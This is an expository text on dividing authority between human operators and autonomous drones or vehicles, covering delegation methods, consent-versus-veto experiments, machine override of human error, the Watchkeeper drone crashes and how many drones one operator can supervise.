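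The central tool is interdependence analysis. For every task, the designer records which party could do it alone, which could do it unreliably or only with help, and which could not do it at all. The designer also records who could assist, and whether the help is necessary or only makes the work faster or more reliable. Optional help matters because a machine that can do a task alone may still do it better with a hint. In the 2011 article, a person who approves an action depends on the computer to propose it, and benefits from knowing the computer's reasoning and confidence. The computer depends on the person for approval and for any constraints on the activity.

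Each dependence then becomes a requirement for observability, predictability or directability in the interface or the vehicle. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) defines these terms for teams of people and rescue drones. Observability means that the progress of the task is visible, including what the humans are doing. Predictability means that the machine's intentions and future activities are clear. Directability means that a human can redirect the machine's resources, activities and priorities.

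The next table applies the analysis to three functions of the coastline search. Several entries come from a river search that Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer worked out with firefighters (*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, 2020).

| | Choosing a route | Classifying a sighting | Dropping a float |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it? | Software, for all six drones at once; the operator, slowly | Software, but it confuses buoys with heads; the operator, in about 40 seconds | Only a drone that carries a float |
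| Who can help? | Local crews who know where currents carry people | A second drone with another angle; the operator | The operator, who judges whether the person can use a float; the boat crew, who know when they will arrive |
| What must be observable? | Water already searched, and from what height | The image, the software's confidence, and what it has dismissed | The drone's position, the person below and the boat's expected arrival |
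| What must be predictable? | Each drone's next leg and its turn for home | What the drone will do while it waits for an answer | When and where the float will fall |
| What must be directable? | Areas to search first, avoid or search more slowly | Confirm, reject, or ask for another view | Approve, move the drop point, or cancel up to release |
| Resulting terms | Software decides within set limits | Software proposes, the operator confirms, and the drone keeps the object in view meanwhile | The operator consents to each drop |

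In the river search, a drone that finds a victim compares how long a float and the rescue boat would each take to arrive. An analysis by levels could easily miss that the machine needs the boat's arrival time from a human. If the software estimates five minutes for the boat and 90 seconds for a float, sending the float makes sense. But if the crew knows that it will be there in one minute, sending the float doesn't make sense, and the crew needs a way to say so. People can also see from the video that a victim is unconscious, is under overhanging branches or is already safe on a rock.

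The same analysis can justify giving the machine more freedom. Agrawal and colleagues describe a drone that starts tracking a possible victim as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, and asks for confirmation while it tracks. At a lower autonomy setting, it must ask before it starts tracking. On the coastline, the freer setting seems clearly better for a single sighting, because following a buoy by mistake wastes only 40 seconds, while losing sight of a swimmer could be fatal. Dropping a float is different because a drone may carry only one.

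Interdependence analysis takes work, since even three functions produced a table with 18 cells. Every entry in the "observable" row also takes up screen space and some of the operator's attention. The method identifies what the parties need from each other, but not whether the operator has time to provide it. Agrawal and colleagues based their scenarios on interviews, design sessions and early field tests, which makes them realistic, but they did not measure whether the resulting design helps find people sooner.

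### Plays, policies and limits

Once the designer has settled the terms, the operator needs a quick way to express them during a mission. In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that operators call plays, as a captain does in team sports. A play for unmanned vehicles is a named plan whose structure both the operator and the software already know. The operator can call it by name alone or add as much detail as time allows.

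On the coastline, a "sweep" command might send one drone along parallel tracks at 60 metres while another drops to 30 metres to inspect anything the first one flags. The operator could order a sweep of the north bay and let the software pick the drones, or could specify the drones, the starting point and the direction. In Miller and Parasuraman's view, a more capable system can take over more of the work, but the operator must then either put effort into detailed instructions or accept less certainty about what the machine will do.

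Unlike a play, which runs once when somebody calls it, a policy is a standing rule about what to do if certain conditions arise, and it stays in force until somebody changes it. One example from the river-search researchers, which came out of discussions with the US Navy, concerns a person overboard. A drone with a low battery would normally fly home. But if it has found the person and no other drone or rescuer is near, the policy is to stay, land on the water when the battery fails and serve as a beacon. A human can override the policy and send the drone home. The sample order for the Pentagon's Orchestrator, to hold position unless a threat crosses a line, is also a policy.

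The British defence company QinetiQ has applied this approach to the authority of the automation itself, in what it calls policy management. For each task, the operator decides in advance how much the software may do on its own and when it must request permission. The negotiation therefore takes place before the operator is busy. However, the operator must foresee the circumstances in which each policy will apply and remember later which policies are in force.

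Policies can conflict with each other and with fixed limits. Suppose the coastline drones must stay above 50 metres near houses and descend to 20 metres to confirm a sighting. A drone that detects an orange shape beside a harbour wall near houses cannot do both. The designer has to rank the rules beforehand or make the drone request a human decision. Testing one rule at a time would not expose the conflict.

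*GURU* describes a recent design that extends this division. The human supervisor sets the mission's intent and constraints, handles exceptions and authorises consequential actions. Software trained on data proposes actions, and a separate rules engine checks each consequential one before it reaches a tool or vehicle. Depending on how serious a violation is, the engine may block the action, lower its priority, start a fallback or refer the matter to the supervisor. Language models may translate the supervisor's wishes into the system's internal format but may not make consequential decisions.

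For teams of aircraft, the design uses named courses of action that resemble plays, such as "left flank", "disperse" and "encircle". The rules exclude any course for which too few aircraft remain active or too few can communicate. Each aircraft then plans its own short-term movements from what it senses and the messages it receives.

MSBAI, the American company that built GURU, tested these teams only in simulation. It counted a run as successful if at least half of the friendly aircraft reached the objective. After the longest training, the aircraft succeeded in 48 percent of one set of 256 unfamiliar runs and 43 percent of another. In a separate comparison, a further round of training raised the success rate from 56 to 70 percent, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 percent.

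The rise in collisions matters for delegating by limits because the prototype's software weighed keeping the aircraft apart against other goals, so it could accept a closer approach in return for progress. The developers acknowledge this and want to make separation a hard constraint with an independent check. If a coastline drone weighs avoiding a crowded beach against its other goals in the same way, a promising enough sighting may lead it to fly over the beach. The tests of the aircraft teams also had no human supervisors, so they do not show that a person can state intent and limits well enough under pressure.

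### What happened when experimenters varied the level

*Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 paper by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reports an experiment on how much of one task to delegate to four simulated drones. The analysis covered 41 participants, whose average age was 24. More than half had never used a drone. In each five-minute mission, the drones flew themselves along routes through a desert town and photographed soldiers. The participant had to make sure each soldier was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose the route with no enemies for a supply convoy.

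Every participant worked under four arrangements, in varying order. In the manual one, the drones found soldiers and the participant classified them. With advice, a message suggested a classification, but the participant still had to select it. With consent, the software had already selected its answer, and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the last arrangement, the software classified and filed each soldier without waiting, and the participant could correct it afterwards. The researchers called this "veto", but it corresponds to level 7 on the ten-level scale, since nobody had a chance to object before the software acted. It is listed in the table as "act and report".

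| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Act and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and act-and-report both led to higher accuracy, lower workload and less distress than advice or manual work, and did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three. Advice brought no significant gain over manual work, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Participants given advice still had to study each picture and make the selection themselves, and they also had a second opinion to consider.

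Rebensky and colleagues favour consent, mainly because of how people handled the software's mistakes. In each mission the drones missed two soldiers, and in the three arrangements where the software classified targets, it mislabelled two more. Under act-and-report, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the missed soldiers, even though they had more time to check. If all 26 targets counted towards the score, the software alone would have got 22 right, or 85 percent, so the person supervising it under act-and-report added only about one correct target per mission.

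The case for consent is reasonable but not strong. The route errors are too few to rank the arrangements, and the study reports no statistical test of them. The wording also varied. Under advice a drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy, while under consent it has "marked" the soldier, which may have made the advice sound less certain. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, but the researchers had excluded six people with unusual trust scores, which could have hidden a difference. Five minutes is also too short for operators to get bored. On a six-hour search, an operator might start confirming the preselected answer without looking, and consent would then work much like act-and-report.

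In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied a vehicle that requests human help. They showed 33 people simulated video of a ground robot carrying supplies, along with the view from a drone about ten seconds ahead of it. In the autonomous mission, the robot stopped at a possible obstacle and then drove on, and the participant could only watch. In the assisted mission, it stopped and prompted the participant to choose whether it should continue or hand over control. Each mission lasted about ten minutes.

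Participants felt more responsible for the outcome when the robot asked them, with an average rating of 3.85 out of 7, against 2.94 when it did not. Their ratings of mental demand hardly differed, at 6.3 and 6.5 out of 20. Andersson and Othman therefore recommend the assisted arrangement. But each scene ended as soon as the participant chose to take over, so nobody ever drove the robot, and the workload figures leave out the most demanding part of the job. The increase in felt responsibility is also only partly reassuring, because even people who decided at every stop rated themselves just below the middle of the scale on average, while the rules for unmanned vehicles often hold the operator fully responsible.

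The drone's view sometimes showed a truck or fallen logs across a road that the robot's own camera showed to be clear. Participants took over in 31.8 percent of these conflicts, compared with 7.6 percent of stops where the two views agreed. The road was open in every conflict, so these takeovers were unnecessary. Caution may still have been sensible, since participants could not be sure which view to believe and several did not know how old the drone's view was. In coactive design terms, the system had made the obstacle observable but not the age of the information. Andersson and Othman proposed displaying the time difference between the two vehicles.

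Participants also rated the system as less reliable in the assisted mission, where it asked for help (4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.1), although the situations were the same. They may have seen the request as a sign of weakness. Participants who made a decision also never saw how the situation turned out, which a designer could easily fix by reporting the result of each decision to the operator.

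### Levels, mixed initiative or coactive design

Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment have compared levels of automation, coactive design and mixed initiative to try to work out when each is worthwhile. In mixed initiative, either the human or the machine may start an exchange or take on part of a task, depending on which is better placed at that moment. With levels of automation, the designer does most of the coordination beforehand by fixing who does what. The other two approaches leave more of the coordination until the mission.

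In *Exploring Human Autonomy Teaming Methods in Challenging Environments*, Stensrud, Valaker and Nummedal (2023) expect levels, and to some degree mixed initiative, to coordinate better and use fewer resources in simple, slowly changing surroundings. They expect coactive design to do better when many elements interact and conditions change fast, because a plan made in advance soon becomes outdated. They suggest combining the approaches within one mission. In the coastline search, fixed levels would suit the transit to the search area, and the closer exchange of coactive design would suit the minutes after a sighting.

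So far the researchers have only an argument and a plan for testing it. They propose to compare three versions of an underwater vehicle system, one for each approach, on tasks such as surveillance. The simple case would be a well-known stretch of Norwegian coast, and the difficult one would be offshore or foreign waters, where seabed maps and knowledge of local traffic are poorer. They would measure how well each version does the job and how much workload it places on the human, and would vary complexity and the pace of change separately to see which matters more.

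Stensrud and colleagues have chosen a difficult setting for coactive design, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and underwater vehicles often depend on sound, which carries little data and arrives late. Human and vehicle may therefore be least able to exchange information in the unfamiliar waters where the researchers expect close cooperation to help most. Unless the trials also vary the quality of the communication link, a poor result could be due to the link rather than to coactive design.

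## Deciding who may take over, and when

Terms of delegation set before a mission do not settle who prevails when the operator and the machine disagree, or when one of them fails to act. Authority over a function is the right to decide or act on it and to overrule the other party. Engineers use the term "trading of authority" for passing control of a function from human to machine, or back, during the mission. A designer has to decide who may start such a trade, on what evidence, and whether the other party can refuse it.

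### When no answer comes

For each decision, the designer can choose among human action, consent, veto and act-and-report. An attentive operator stops bad proposals under both consent and veto, so the choice between those two matters mostly when the operator doesn't respond.

| Arrangement | If the operator does not respond | A decision it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| The human acts | Nothing happens | Calling off the coastline search |
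| Consent | The machine holds back, and a good proposal goes to waste | Attacking a vehicle that may be civilian |
| Veto | The machine acts, and a bad proposal goes through | Moving a drone to the next bay |
| Act and report | The machine has already acted | Climbing to avoid a mast |

Suppose a drone's proposals are right nine times in ten, and the operator fails to respond to 20 of them. If the drone needs the operator's consent to act, it carries out none of the 20, missing 18 good actions and avoiding two bad ones. If it acts unless the operator vetoes, it carries out all 20. Requiring consent is better here only if a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as missing a right one. That can be true of an attack that might kill civilians, but not of choosing a bay, since the drone can always leave again.

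Requiring the operator's consent before a drone drops its only float helps avoid wasting it on a lobster buoy, but a busy operator could leave a swimmer without it, which may be worse. Consent therefore suits this decision only if the operator answers promptly. A designer could switch from consent to veto after a set time, so that the drone drops the float unless somebody objects.

A veto is little use if the operator has too little time to use it. The coastline operator has 15 seconds to object to a drone's choice of bay, but with four drones spends two-thirds of the time in 40-second exchanges. A veto period that begins in the first 25 seconds of an exchange ends before the operator is free. If proposals arrive at random, the operator misses about four in ten of them. For those proposals, the veto becomes act-and-report, although nobody chose that arrangement.

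*Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) compared consent and veto in a driving simulator. Each of 40 drivers sat in a self-driving car that came up behind traffic moving at 20 kilometres an hour, while cars in the next lane were travelling at 60. The consent version of the car overtook only if the driver pressed a button within six seconds. The veto version overtook after six seconds unless the driver pressed the button. Drivers trusted and accepted the consent version more, because they could check the next lane before the car moved.

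The same drivers preferred two simpler versions to both of these. One just followed the slow traffic, and the other suggested the driver take the wheel and overtake. The experiment measured what people are comfortable with when nothing is urgent, so it doesn't show which arrangement is safer when waiting is dangerous.

### Must the human always be in command?

The principle that the human must be in command took its most detailed form in aviation, in response to accidents in which pilots no longer understood what their automation was doing. Inagaki questions whether the principle must always hold, because people fail too. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9 percent of the drivers had neither braked nor steered.

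Training helps, but it does not remove the problem. On 1 July 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany although both carried equipment that had calculated how to avoid the collision. Its advice was for one crew to descend and the other to climb, but the second crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction and descended too. The equipment had no authority to fly the manoeuvre itself.

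Inagaki distinguishes two kinds of human failure. A person may fail to do what the situation requires, such as turning a drone away from a crowded beach, or may do something it forbids, such as ordering a drone to climb into the path of a rescue helicopter. In either case, the designer can limit the machine to a warning or let it perform the missing action or block the wrong one.

Hardly anyone objects to human-initiated trading, in which the operator decides to take control or give it back. Machine-initiated trading, in which the machine takes control on its own judgement, is disputed. It also complicates responsibility, since the law may still hold the pilot or master answerable for an action the machine took against their wishes.

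A machine can also start a trade in the other direction, by handing a function to the human. Inagaki's example is a car that keeps itself in its lane and detects that the driver has stopped taking part in the steering. It could suggest that the driver take over, or announce that it will hand over in a few seconds. The worst choice would be to switch itself off silently, because the driver would still expect it to follow the road and might not know to take over. How well people take over after a warning is a separate problem.

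### When the machine may be wrong about the human

A machine that corrects people will sometimes correct them wrongly. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) allowed for such errors in a probability analysis and proved that the machine should still act on its own judgement in certain situations.

Suppose the drone's software raises an alarm because the operator seems to have missed a danger. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is right and $r$ the probability that a warning alone would make the operator act in time. Let $H$ be the harm if nobody acts, and $F$ the cost of an unnecessary intervention. If the machine's action reliably prevents the harm, acting beats warning when

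$$p(1-r)H > (1-p)F$$

Suppose the drone approaching the beach would cause 100 units of harm by continuing after a correct alarm and 5 by turning round needlessly, and the operator responds to half of all warnings in time. If 80 percent of alarms are correct, the expected harm is 40 from waiting for the operator (0.8 × 0.5 × 100) and 1 from turning automatically (0.2 × 5), so the drone should turn itself round.

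$p$ can be far lower than the quality of the detector suggests. Suppose the operator misses a danger in one approach out of 1,000, and the detector catches 99 percent of these cases but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 approaches it will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9 percent of its alarms are right. Both sides of the inequality then come to about 4.5, which barely justifies taking control. A gentler intervention is easier to justify. If the drone only stops and hovers, the loss from a needless intervention is 1 instead of 5, and the right side falls to 0.9.

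Time also matters, because $r$ falls as the danger gets closer. Inagaki analysed this for an engine-failure alarm during an airliner's take-off. If an engine fails, the pilot should stop the aircraft below a speed called V1 and continue the take-off from V1 onwards. Inagaki assumed that the alarm might be false and that the pilot might misjudge it or hesitate. If the alarm comes well below V1, the expected loss is lowest with the pilot in charge, because the pilot may recognise a false alarm. If it comes so close to V1 that neither pilot nor computer could begin to stop in time, the computer should have the authority to continue the take-off. Between these two cases, the best choice depends on the particular numbers.

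In theory, a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would have made the human as good as the computer in those last moments. In a simulator experiment the display did help, but some aircraft still overran the runway when people kept full authority, whereas none did when the computer could take over. Take-off suits this kind of analysis unusually well because the right action changes at V1. A drone operator rarely has such a clear boundary, so the designer would have to estimate one for each hazard.

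### Protection that people cannot override

When a machine intervenes against a wrong action, the human can override it under soft protection but not under hard protection. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, Inagaki (2018) gives the example of a driver who starts to change lanes while another car is approaching from behind. A car with hard protection locks the steering wheel or cancels the driver's steering input.

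Inagaki writes that letting a machine stop a driver from swerving in front of an approaching car works if somebody can guarantee that the machine's judgement is never mistaken or incomplete. But if a tanker full of petrol brakes suddenly just ahead and the driver cannot stop in time, swerving may be the smaller risk, and a machine that considers only the car behind will prevent it.

In driving experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, hard protection prevented collisions, but some drivers would not accept it, mainly because it overruled what they were trying to do. Soft protection let drivers override the car, but they sometimes misunderstood why it had intervened, or which object it was reacting to, and overriding it could take them into the danger. Inagaki does not blame them, since they often could not see what the sensors had detected.

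A private motorist who dislikes a system that can take over control can refuse to buy it, but an employer can order drone operators to use one. The operators' dislike still matters, because those who distrust a protection will look for ways round it, and those who answer for the outcome have a fair complaint if they could not prevent it. Regulators have nonetheless accepted some machine authority on the road. Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka (2024) explain in *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre* that UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

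For drones, hard protection makes the most sense where the machine has better evidence than the operator and legitimate exceptions are very rare. An altitude ceiling that keeps drones out of a rescue helicopter's airspace might qualify. Operators should be able to override an automatic return on low battery, because a drone that has found someone in the water may be worth sacrificing.

### Auto-GCAS, an example from crewed aircraft

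The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), a system from crewed aircraft that is in regular service, can automatically take control from the pilot. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16 fighters in 2014 to keep disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilots from flying into the ground.

When the system predicts a collision with the terrain, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot doesn't pull up hard enough, the system takes control and flies the recovery, then gives control back once it finds no further threatening terrain. The protection is soft, meaning that a conscious pilot can override the recovery.

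The design fits the inequality above. Hills do not move, so a stored map gives good evidence and false alarms can be rare. The system waits until almost the last moment when a recovery would still work. An alert pilot would already have reacted by then, so $r$ is low. The manoeuvre takes seconds and usually has little downside for the pilot.

A coastline drone could protect itself from cliffs in the same way, and the delay in the link is another reason to let it. The crowded beach is harder because no stored map shows where people are standing. The drone would have to detect them, which would cause more false alarms, or treat the whole beach as forbidden.

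Returning control is also harder with a drone than with a fighter jet. A fighter pilot is in the cockpit when the recovery ends, but the coastline operator may be halfway through a 40-second exchange with another drone. The recovered drone should hover in a safe place until the operator accepts control.

### A rule for when to ask

Most of a drone's requests are not emergencies. The machine could decide well enough alone, and the operator could decide somewhat better, but asking takes time. Let $p_M$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities that the machine and the human choose correctly. A correct choice is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each minute of delay costs $c$. If the answer takes $t$ minutes, asking pays when

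$$p_H - ct > p_M, \quad \text{or} \quad t < \frac{p_H - p_M}{c}$$

If a machine is right 90 percent of the time and a human 97 percent, asking the human adds 0.07 to the expected value of the decision, counting a correct decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If each minute of delay subtracts 0.2, asking is worthwhile only if the answer comes within 21 seconds. If each minute subtracts 0.02, the limit is three and a half minutes.

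The coastline operator needs 40 seconds to deal with a request. When delay is more harmful, that is too long, so the drone should decide for itself even if the operator is free, although the operator would judge better. When delay is less harmful, the drone should ask unless requests from other drones would delay the answer past the time limit.

A classifier's average accuracy can hide large differences between pictures. One that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be right 99 percent of the time on clear pictures and 60 percent on blurred ones. It should never send the clear ones to the human, because it beats the human's average on them. The human may also do worse on the blurred ones, at perhaps 90 percent, but the difference is now 0.30, so an answer is worth waiting up to 90 seconds for, even when the penalty for delay is high. Choosing pictures this way works only if the software's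 confidence scores match how often it is right, which the designer has to check on pictures from the coast where it will be used.

The rule also depends on an answer coming. Suppose delay carries a penalty of 0.2 a minute, half of all requests get an answer after 10 seconds, and the other half never get one. A drone that waits 21 seconds before acting alone gains 0.037 on each answered request and loses 0.07 on each unanswered one, so it would do better never to ask. If nine requests in ten got an answer, asking would be better than not asking. The 21-second limit therefore applies only when the drone can count on an answer, and a designer should not simply adopt it as the time-out.

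*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) addresses what software should do when a human does not reply to a request for a decision. Earlier methods made the software choose once between acting alone and asking a human and waiting. This failed badly when the researchers tried it in a team of people and software agents, because a human who did not reply could hold up everyone who depended on the decision.

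A transfer-of-control strategy replaces a single choice of who decides with a planned sequence of steps that continues until somebody decides. The agent may try to decide alone, hand the decision to a human, take it back, or change the team's arrangements to allow more time. For example, it may first try to decide, then tell the others that the joint activity will start late, and then ask the human. The agent has to plan the whole sequence in advance because one long postponement may disrupt the team less than repeatedly taking control and giving it back.

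On the coastline, the system could gain time by circling a possible swimmer while the request waits. If circling reduces the loss from delay from 0.2 to 0.02 a minute, the time limit for a useful answer rises from 21 seconds to three and a half minutes. But circling also leaves other water unsearched. If that adds an initial loss of 0.03, the human's advantage falls to 0.04 and the limit to two minutes.

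Scerri and his co-authors tested their method for more than six months in their own office at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had a software agent that rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered meals. The agents made thousands of decisions about whether to act or ask, and often transferred control several times when a user did not reply. Users still wanted to forbid some actions and reserve some decisions for themselves, so the researchers added constraints that the agents could not break.

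In separate experiments, Scerri and colleagues found that agents acted more autonomously when changing the team's arrangements caused very little or very great disruption than when the disruption was moderate. Making postponement less disruptive will therefore not necessarily send more decisions to the human. The office trial had encouraging results for unanswered requests, but the worst outcome there was a missed meeting or the wrong lunch.

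### When an order breaks the machine's plan

Operators also intervene without being asked, and a sensible order can disrupt a plan they cannot see. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, argue that most research on shared authority overlooks this problem, treating the machine as fallible but accepting the operator's inputs as they are. If an operator and an autopilot steer a drone in different directions at once, they may cause an accident even if either course alone would have been safe.

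They define a conflict as a mismatch between the plan and what is happening, which shows up as an inconsistency in some resource. A resource can be energy, a permission, a piece of information or a task. Each one carries a record of who or what produced it, so the software can trace a conflict to its origin. An operator's order may contradict the machine's plan, demand something physically impossible or break a procedure. The machine, the outside world or a change in the procedures can also disrupt what the operator is doing. In each case, the software looks for a new allocation of resources that removes the conflict.

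Suppose a coastline drone has nine minutes of battery left and needs five to get home. The operator orders a second pass over an orange shape, which would take six. If the drone obeys, it comes down in the sea two minutes short of home. If it ignores the order, the operator will believe the pass is under way. Better software would show the shortfall and offer a four-minute pass or a second drone. It would also let the operator choose the full pass and lose the aircraft.

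Mercier and colleagues argue against giving this job to agents that learn how much to involve the human, because it is hard to validate how such agents will behave in unexpected situations. That is a fair warning about applying the office agents' methods to vehicles. Their own proposal offers a useful way to classify conflicts, but it was at an early stage, with trials planned on small ground robots that look for fires, and it provides no evidence on how operators react when software questions their orders.

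### The Watchkeeper crashes

Watchkeeper is a British Army reconnaissance drone. It takes off and lands automatically, and its crew can control it only by sending commands to its computer. The computer aborts a landing if certain readings go out of limits. The crew can also abort a landing, and can override many of the automatic aborts. In at least three crashes, the crew had used an override or intervened in another way.

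WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014 while a civilian crew was operating it. According to FlightGlobal, the crew worried that the laser altimeters would perform badly over a wet runway and cause an automatic abort, so they selected an override for differences between the altimeters. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* gives the official finding that the system wrongly registered a landing while the drone was still on final approach and pitched it into the ground.

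The Army resumed flying in March 2015 and lost WK006 in a similar way less than eight months later, at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reconstructs that accident from the drone's records. The drone had no wheel switch to signal a landing because the manufacturer, Thales, thought rough airstrips would damage one. Instead, software inferred a landing from altitude, acceleration and rotation. It was meant to check for a touchdown only within a metre of the runway.

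On 2 November 2015, fog and low cloud covered the airfield. Cloud beneath the drone was known to cause false ground-proximity warnings, so before the first approach the crew followed their reference cards and selected an override called altitude deviation. The laser altimeters then measured the distance to the cloud instead of the ground. They gave heights of less than a metre while the drone was more than 300 feet up, and the software began checking for a touchdown.

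| Approach | Overrides selected | What the software registered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Altitude deviation | Height below one metre | Automatic abort after 2.8 seconds |
| Second | Altitude deviation | A touchdown, then a bounce | Automatic abort |
| Third | Altitude deviation and master override | A touchdown, a bounce, then "on ground" at 325 feet | No abort; crash |

After the first abort, the crew repeated the command to land, expecting the drone to resume its approach. Instead, it turned towards the start of the landing route, and the crew had to abort by hand. Mercier and his co-authors describe this kind of conflict, in which a reasonable order has a different meaning within the machine's plan.

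After the second abort, the crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, and then selected master override, which suppresses every automatic abort so that only the crew can abort the landing. On the third approach, the drone flew for almost a minute while its computer registered that it was on the ground. Seven metres above the runway, the software began the next step after a landing and pushed the nose down so that the front wheel would grip. Nobody was hurt, but the drone hit the runway at 35 degrees and was beyond economical repair.

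The crew had not caused the software fault, and they had followed their cards in selecting the first override. But the automatic aborts had twice saved the drone from that fault, and master override removed them. Guidance recommended master override for cases where another circuit might increase the risk to life. The drone had been flying for less than five hours with enough fuel for about 14, so the crew did not have to decide quickly. In terms of the rule for asking, delay would have done little harm, and they could have spent longer finding out why the landings were failing.

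The crew could also still have prevented the crash by aborting manually, which works even under master override. Any abort would have reset the computer's record to "in air". But they first needed to know that the record was wrong. Their screens had shown a "land status timeout" on every approach and, briefly, an "air jump". Neither message makes it clear that the computer has registered a landing. The inquiry also notes, in its list of overrides, that the ones for ground proximity and altitude deviation were known to be swapped.

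The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* dates WK050's crash near West Wales Airport to 13 June 2018. This time the software made the opposite error. Forces News reports that the drone landed beyond its intended touchdown point but the computer failed to register the landing, so the drone aborted near the end of the runway and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine when it was 12 metres up, and it glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres past the intended touchdown point.

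The official report found that the drone "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could have tried to land again if the crew had left it alone. (Forces News dropped a "not" from its sentence about whether the crew took control, but the quotation makes sense only if it describes what would have happened had they not intervened.) The pilot saw the drone take off again when it should have been stopping, and had little time to work out why. Cutting the engine may well have seemed like the cautious choice.

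These crashes are strong evidence that a right to intervene can do harm when the crew cannot tell what the computer has registered. They do not show how often overrides help, because a landing saved by an override does not lead to an accident inquiry. They also do not show that the automation should have had final authority, since it produced the false landing. *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (The Register, 2016) reports that, after the WK006 inquiry, the head of the Defence Safety Authority said flying with the flawed logic "still carries an undefined safety risk" unless other causes of a false landing could be ruled out.

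More training would help crews only up to a point. After two more Watchkeepers were lost in 2017, in accidents involving flight control problems and cold weather, a former head of the authority criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for giving operators "a disproportionate level of complexity", according to Janes. A simpler design could show which protections each override removes and cancel the override after one approach. The computer could also compare its landing record with its other height readings. On WK006's last approach, the drone was 325 feet above the runway by barometric altitude when the software registered it as on the ground.

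## How many vehicles one person can supervise

The Watchkeeper crews had only one drone to understand and still lost track of what its computer had registered. An operator with several vehicles has to divide their attention between them, and must work out what a vehicle has been doing whenever it needs help. Engineers usually use a number called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one operator can supervise.

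### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up. A coastline drone that works alone for 200 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of attention takes up 40 seconds in every 240, or one sixth. Fan-out is the inverse of that fraction. With $NT$ for neglect time and $IT$ for interaction time,

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{200 + 40}{40} = 6$$

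Neglect time depends partly on the designer's standards. In Olsen and Goodrich's account, a robot becomes less effective the longer it goes unattended, and its neglect time ends when its effectiveness falls below the lowest acceptable level. A designer who accepts a sloppier search therefore gets a higher fan-out from the same drone. Slowing a robot down can also raise its fan-out, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it gets no more done.

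Olsen and Wood found in *Fan-out* that measuring neglect time in advance gave figures that were too high. They had placed simulated robots at random, given them random goals and timed them until they stopped making progress. But real users stepped in earlier, because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get round a small problem. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and divided that by interaction time.

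If a coastline drone hovers during each exchange, its activity time is 200 seconds, and this version of fan-out gives five instead of six. Both answers are right, because when six drones take perfect turns, five are searching at any moment while the sixth has the operator's attention.

Interaction time is harder to measure because the operator spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling should both take longer as the number of robots grows, so a designer who times an operator with one drone and uses that time in the formula will overestimate fan-out. If interactions in the coastline example lengthen from 40 to 50 seconds once there are several drones, fan-out drops from six to five.

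### Drones that call at the same time

A fan-out of six also assumes that each drone needs attention just as the operator finishes with the previous one. When several drones need attention at once, a queue forms, even if the operator has enough time on average.

Suppose the drones' working times and the exchanges vary at random around their averages of 200 and 40 seconds. They follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and very long ones rare. The operator takes calls in order, and a waiting drone makes no further calls. With $N$ drones, the operator is free for this share of the time:

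$$P_0 = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\left(\frac{IT}{NT}\right)^k}$$

For four drones, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.48 + 0.192 + 0.038 = 2.51, so the operator is free 40 percent of the time and busy 60 percent. The average wait before the operator responds is

$$W = \frac{N \times IT}{1 - P_0} - NT - IT$$

which comes to 26 seconds. The table gives the results for other fleets.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Drones searching, on average | Calls still waiting after 30 seconds |
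|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 7 s | 1.6 | 8% |
| 4 | 60% | 26 s | 3.0 | 28% |
| 5 | 72% | 40 s | 3.6 | 40% |
| 6 | 81% | 57 s | 4.0 | 52% |
| 8 | 93% | 104 s | 4.6 | 75% |

Six drones is therefore the upper limit for one operator, and a poor number to assign. Going from four to six adds only one drone to the number searching and more than doubles the average wait. The operator can never keep more than five drones searching, however many the organisation buys, because each needs 40 seconds of attention for every 200 seconds of work.

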